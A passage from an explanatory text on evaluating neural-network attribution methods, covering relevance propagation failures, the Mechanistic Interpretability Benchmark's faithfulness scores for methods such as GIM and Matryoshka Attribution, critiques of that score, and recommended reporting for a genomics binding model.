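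Relevance propagation failed for another reason. A counter that has returned to 0 receives no relevance, so it has none to pass back to the letters it counted earlier. Hao tested this in the network that compares a's and b's by making its memory slightly leaky, so that the counter did not return exactly to 0. A setting m controls the leak, and a larger m means less of it:

| m | Accuracy of the network | Maps in which a stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's was blank |
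|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90.1% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| 8 | 100% | 42.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 92.3% |
| 12 | 100% | 99.8% |

The map was more often blank where the letters mattered when the network did its job better. Trained networks are probably less extreme than these, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such failures happen in practice. They show that a method can work well on one network and fail on another that gives the same answers, and a user rarely knows which kind of network she has.

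### A benchmark for real language models

Nobody knows the correct map for a large language model, so benchmarks for these models score explanation methods by ablation. The best known is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025. In the part relevant here, methods rank a model's components, such as heads and feed-forward networks, or the connections between them. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2 billion and Llama-3.1 with 8 billion. The tasks are completing a sentence with the right name, addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions, and easy and hard science questions. The benchmark includes 12 of the possible model-task combinations.

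Each input comes with a second one that has a different answer. The benchmark keeps the k highest-ranked parts and replaces all others with their activity on the second input. Let Dₖ be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the second input's answer. Then

faithfulness(k) = (Dₖ − D₀) / (D_all − D₀)

If the difference is −3 with everything replaced, 3 in the whole model and 1.5 with the chosen parts, their faithfulness is 4.5/6 = 0.75. The main score, CPR, is the area under the curve of faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the parts.

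Edin and colleagues give these results on the public test set, where GIM is their method of correcting gradients for parts that can stand in for one another:

| Method | Average | Name task, Qwen-2.5 | Arithmetic, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Plain gradient patching | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Gradient patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 1.63 | 0.99 |
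| GIM | 2.13 | 2.02 | 1.09 |

Averaging gradients along a path helped a lot, most of all on the name task in Qwen-2.5, where plain gradients did no better than a random order. GIM led on the benchmark's first score but was only about level with the integrated-gradients form on the second, which measures how far the chosen parts are from behaving like the whole model. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is mainly better at telling positive effects from negative ones, a distinction the second score ignores.

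The treatment of signs can distort other removal tests too. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, blame it for some of integrated gradients' poor results in the remove-and-retrain test. Removing the highest-scoring pixels first leaves those with strongly negative scores, which often lie on the object, where a retrained network can use them. When the researchers instead removed the 90 per cent of pixels with the largest absolute scores, accuracy fell below the level for random removal.

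In September 2026, Arora and colleagues reported an average of 5.6 for Matryoshka Attribution on the benchmark's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It led on every combination of model and task, by between 46 and 343 per cent. (The 2.13 for GIM comes from the public test set, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

They also describe two flaws in the score that put them first. First, faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some sizes can hide failures at others. Second, the score gives most of its weight to large sets of parts. The range from 50 to 100 per cent makes up half of the scale, while the range from 0.1 to 1 per cent, where researchers would hope to find a compact explanation, makes up less than a hundredth. A random order still scores about 0.25, because its faithfulness rises from about 0 to 1 over the last half of the scale, and the area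 under that slope is 0.5 × 0.5.

The score has no upper limit, but a ranking whose chosen parts behaved like the whole model, however many were chosen, would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the chosen parts shifted the logit difference several times as far as the whole model does. This is probably because the ranking leaves out parts that work against the answer, such as the suppressing heads in the Pythia models. Such a ranking is useful for finding what pushes the model towards an answer, but it doesn't faithfully describe the intact model.

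Arora and colleagues propose another score, compactness, which counts how often the chosen parts still favour the right answer and gives small sets much more weight. On this score, their method beat integrated gradients for some kinds of parts and came second by a small margin for others. It also beat integrated gradients when they trained it more often on small sets, but this made its main score somewhat worse.

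A more basic objection is that Matryoshka Attribution learns its ranking using the same kind of replacement that the benchmark uses to score it. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work on input maps, which found that a removal score can be optimised directly and that the resulting ranking is no longer meant to describe the model. A hidden test set guards against memorising examples, but not against optimising for the score.

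The objection is weaker if the goal is only to find which parts are enough to keep an answer when the rest are replaced in this way. Training for that goal is reasonable, and the score measures it. To support the broader claim that the ranking shows what the model normally uses, the method would need to pass a test that isn't based on its training goal, such as finding the working parts of a hand-built network.

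### What to report about one map

Zhou and colleagues, who surveyed the genomics papers, recommend applying at least three methods of different kinds and reporting how well they agree. They treat strong disagreement as a warning and would stop the analysis there. That seems too strict, since a gradient and an integrated gradient can differ because they measure different things, but readers should still know about the disagreement. For any laboratory tests that follow, Zhou and colleagues advise choosing the targets in advance and at random from the whole range of scores, not just the top.

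For a map of the CTCF network, a report could fit into six points, given here with invented details:

- The method and its settings: integrated gradients with 100 steps. DeepLIFT shared 13 of the top 20 letters in a typical sequence, and in silico mutagenesis shared nine.
- The output: the logit for binding, not the probability.
- The replacement value: 20 shuffled copies of each sequence as starting points for the map, and the motif's own letters in random order for the removal test.
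- The controls: random scores, 100 other stretches of the same length in each sequence, and a map of the same network with random weights.
- The number of cases: all 1,900 bound sequences in the test set. The three in the figure came from a random draw.
- The failures: in 640 sequences, the highest-scoring stretch missed the motif. In another 210 it covered the motif, but scrambling it lowered the logit no more than scrambling other stretches did. Those 210 maps looked right, and the test found no sign that the prediction depended on what they highlighted.
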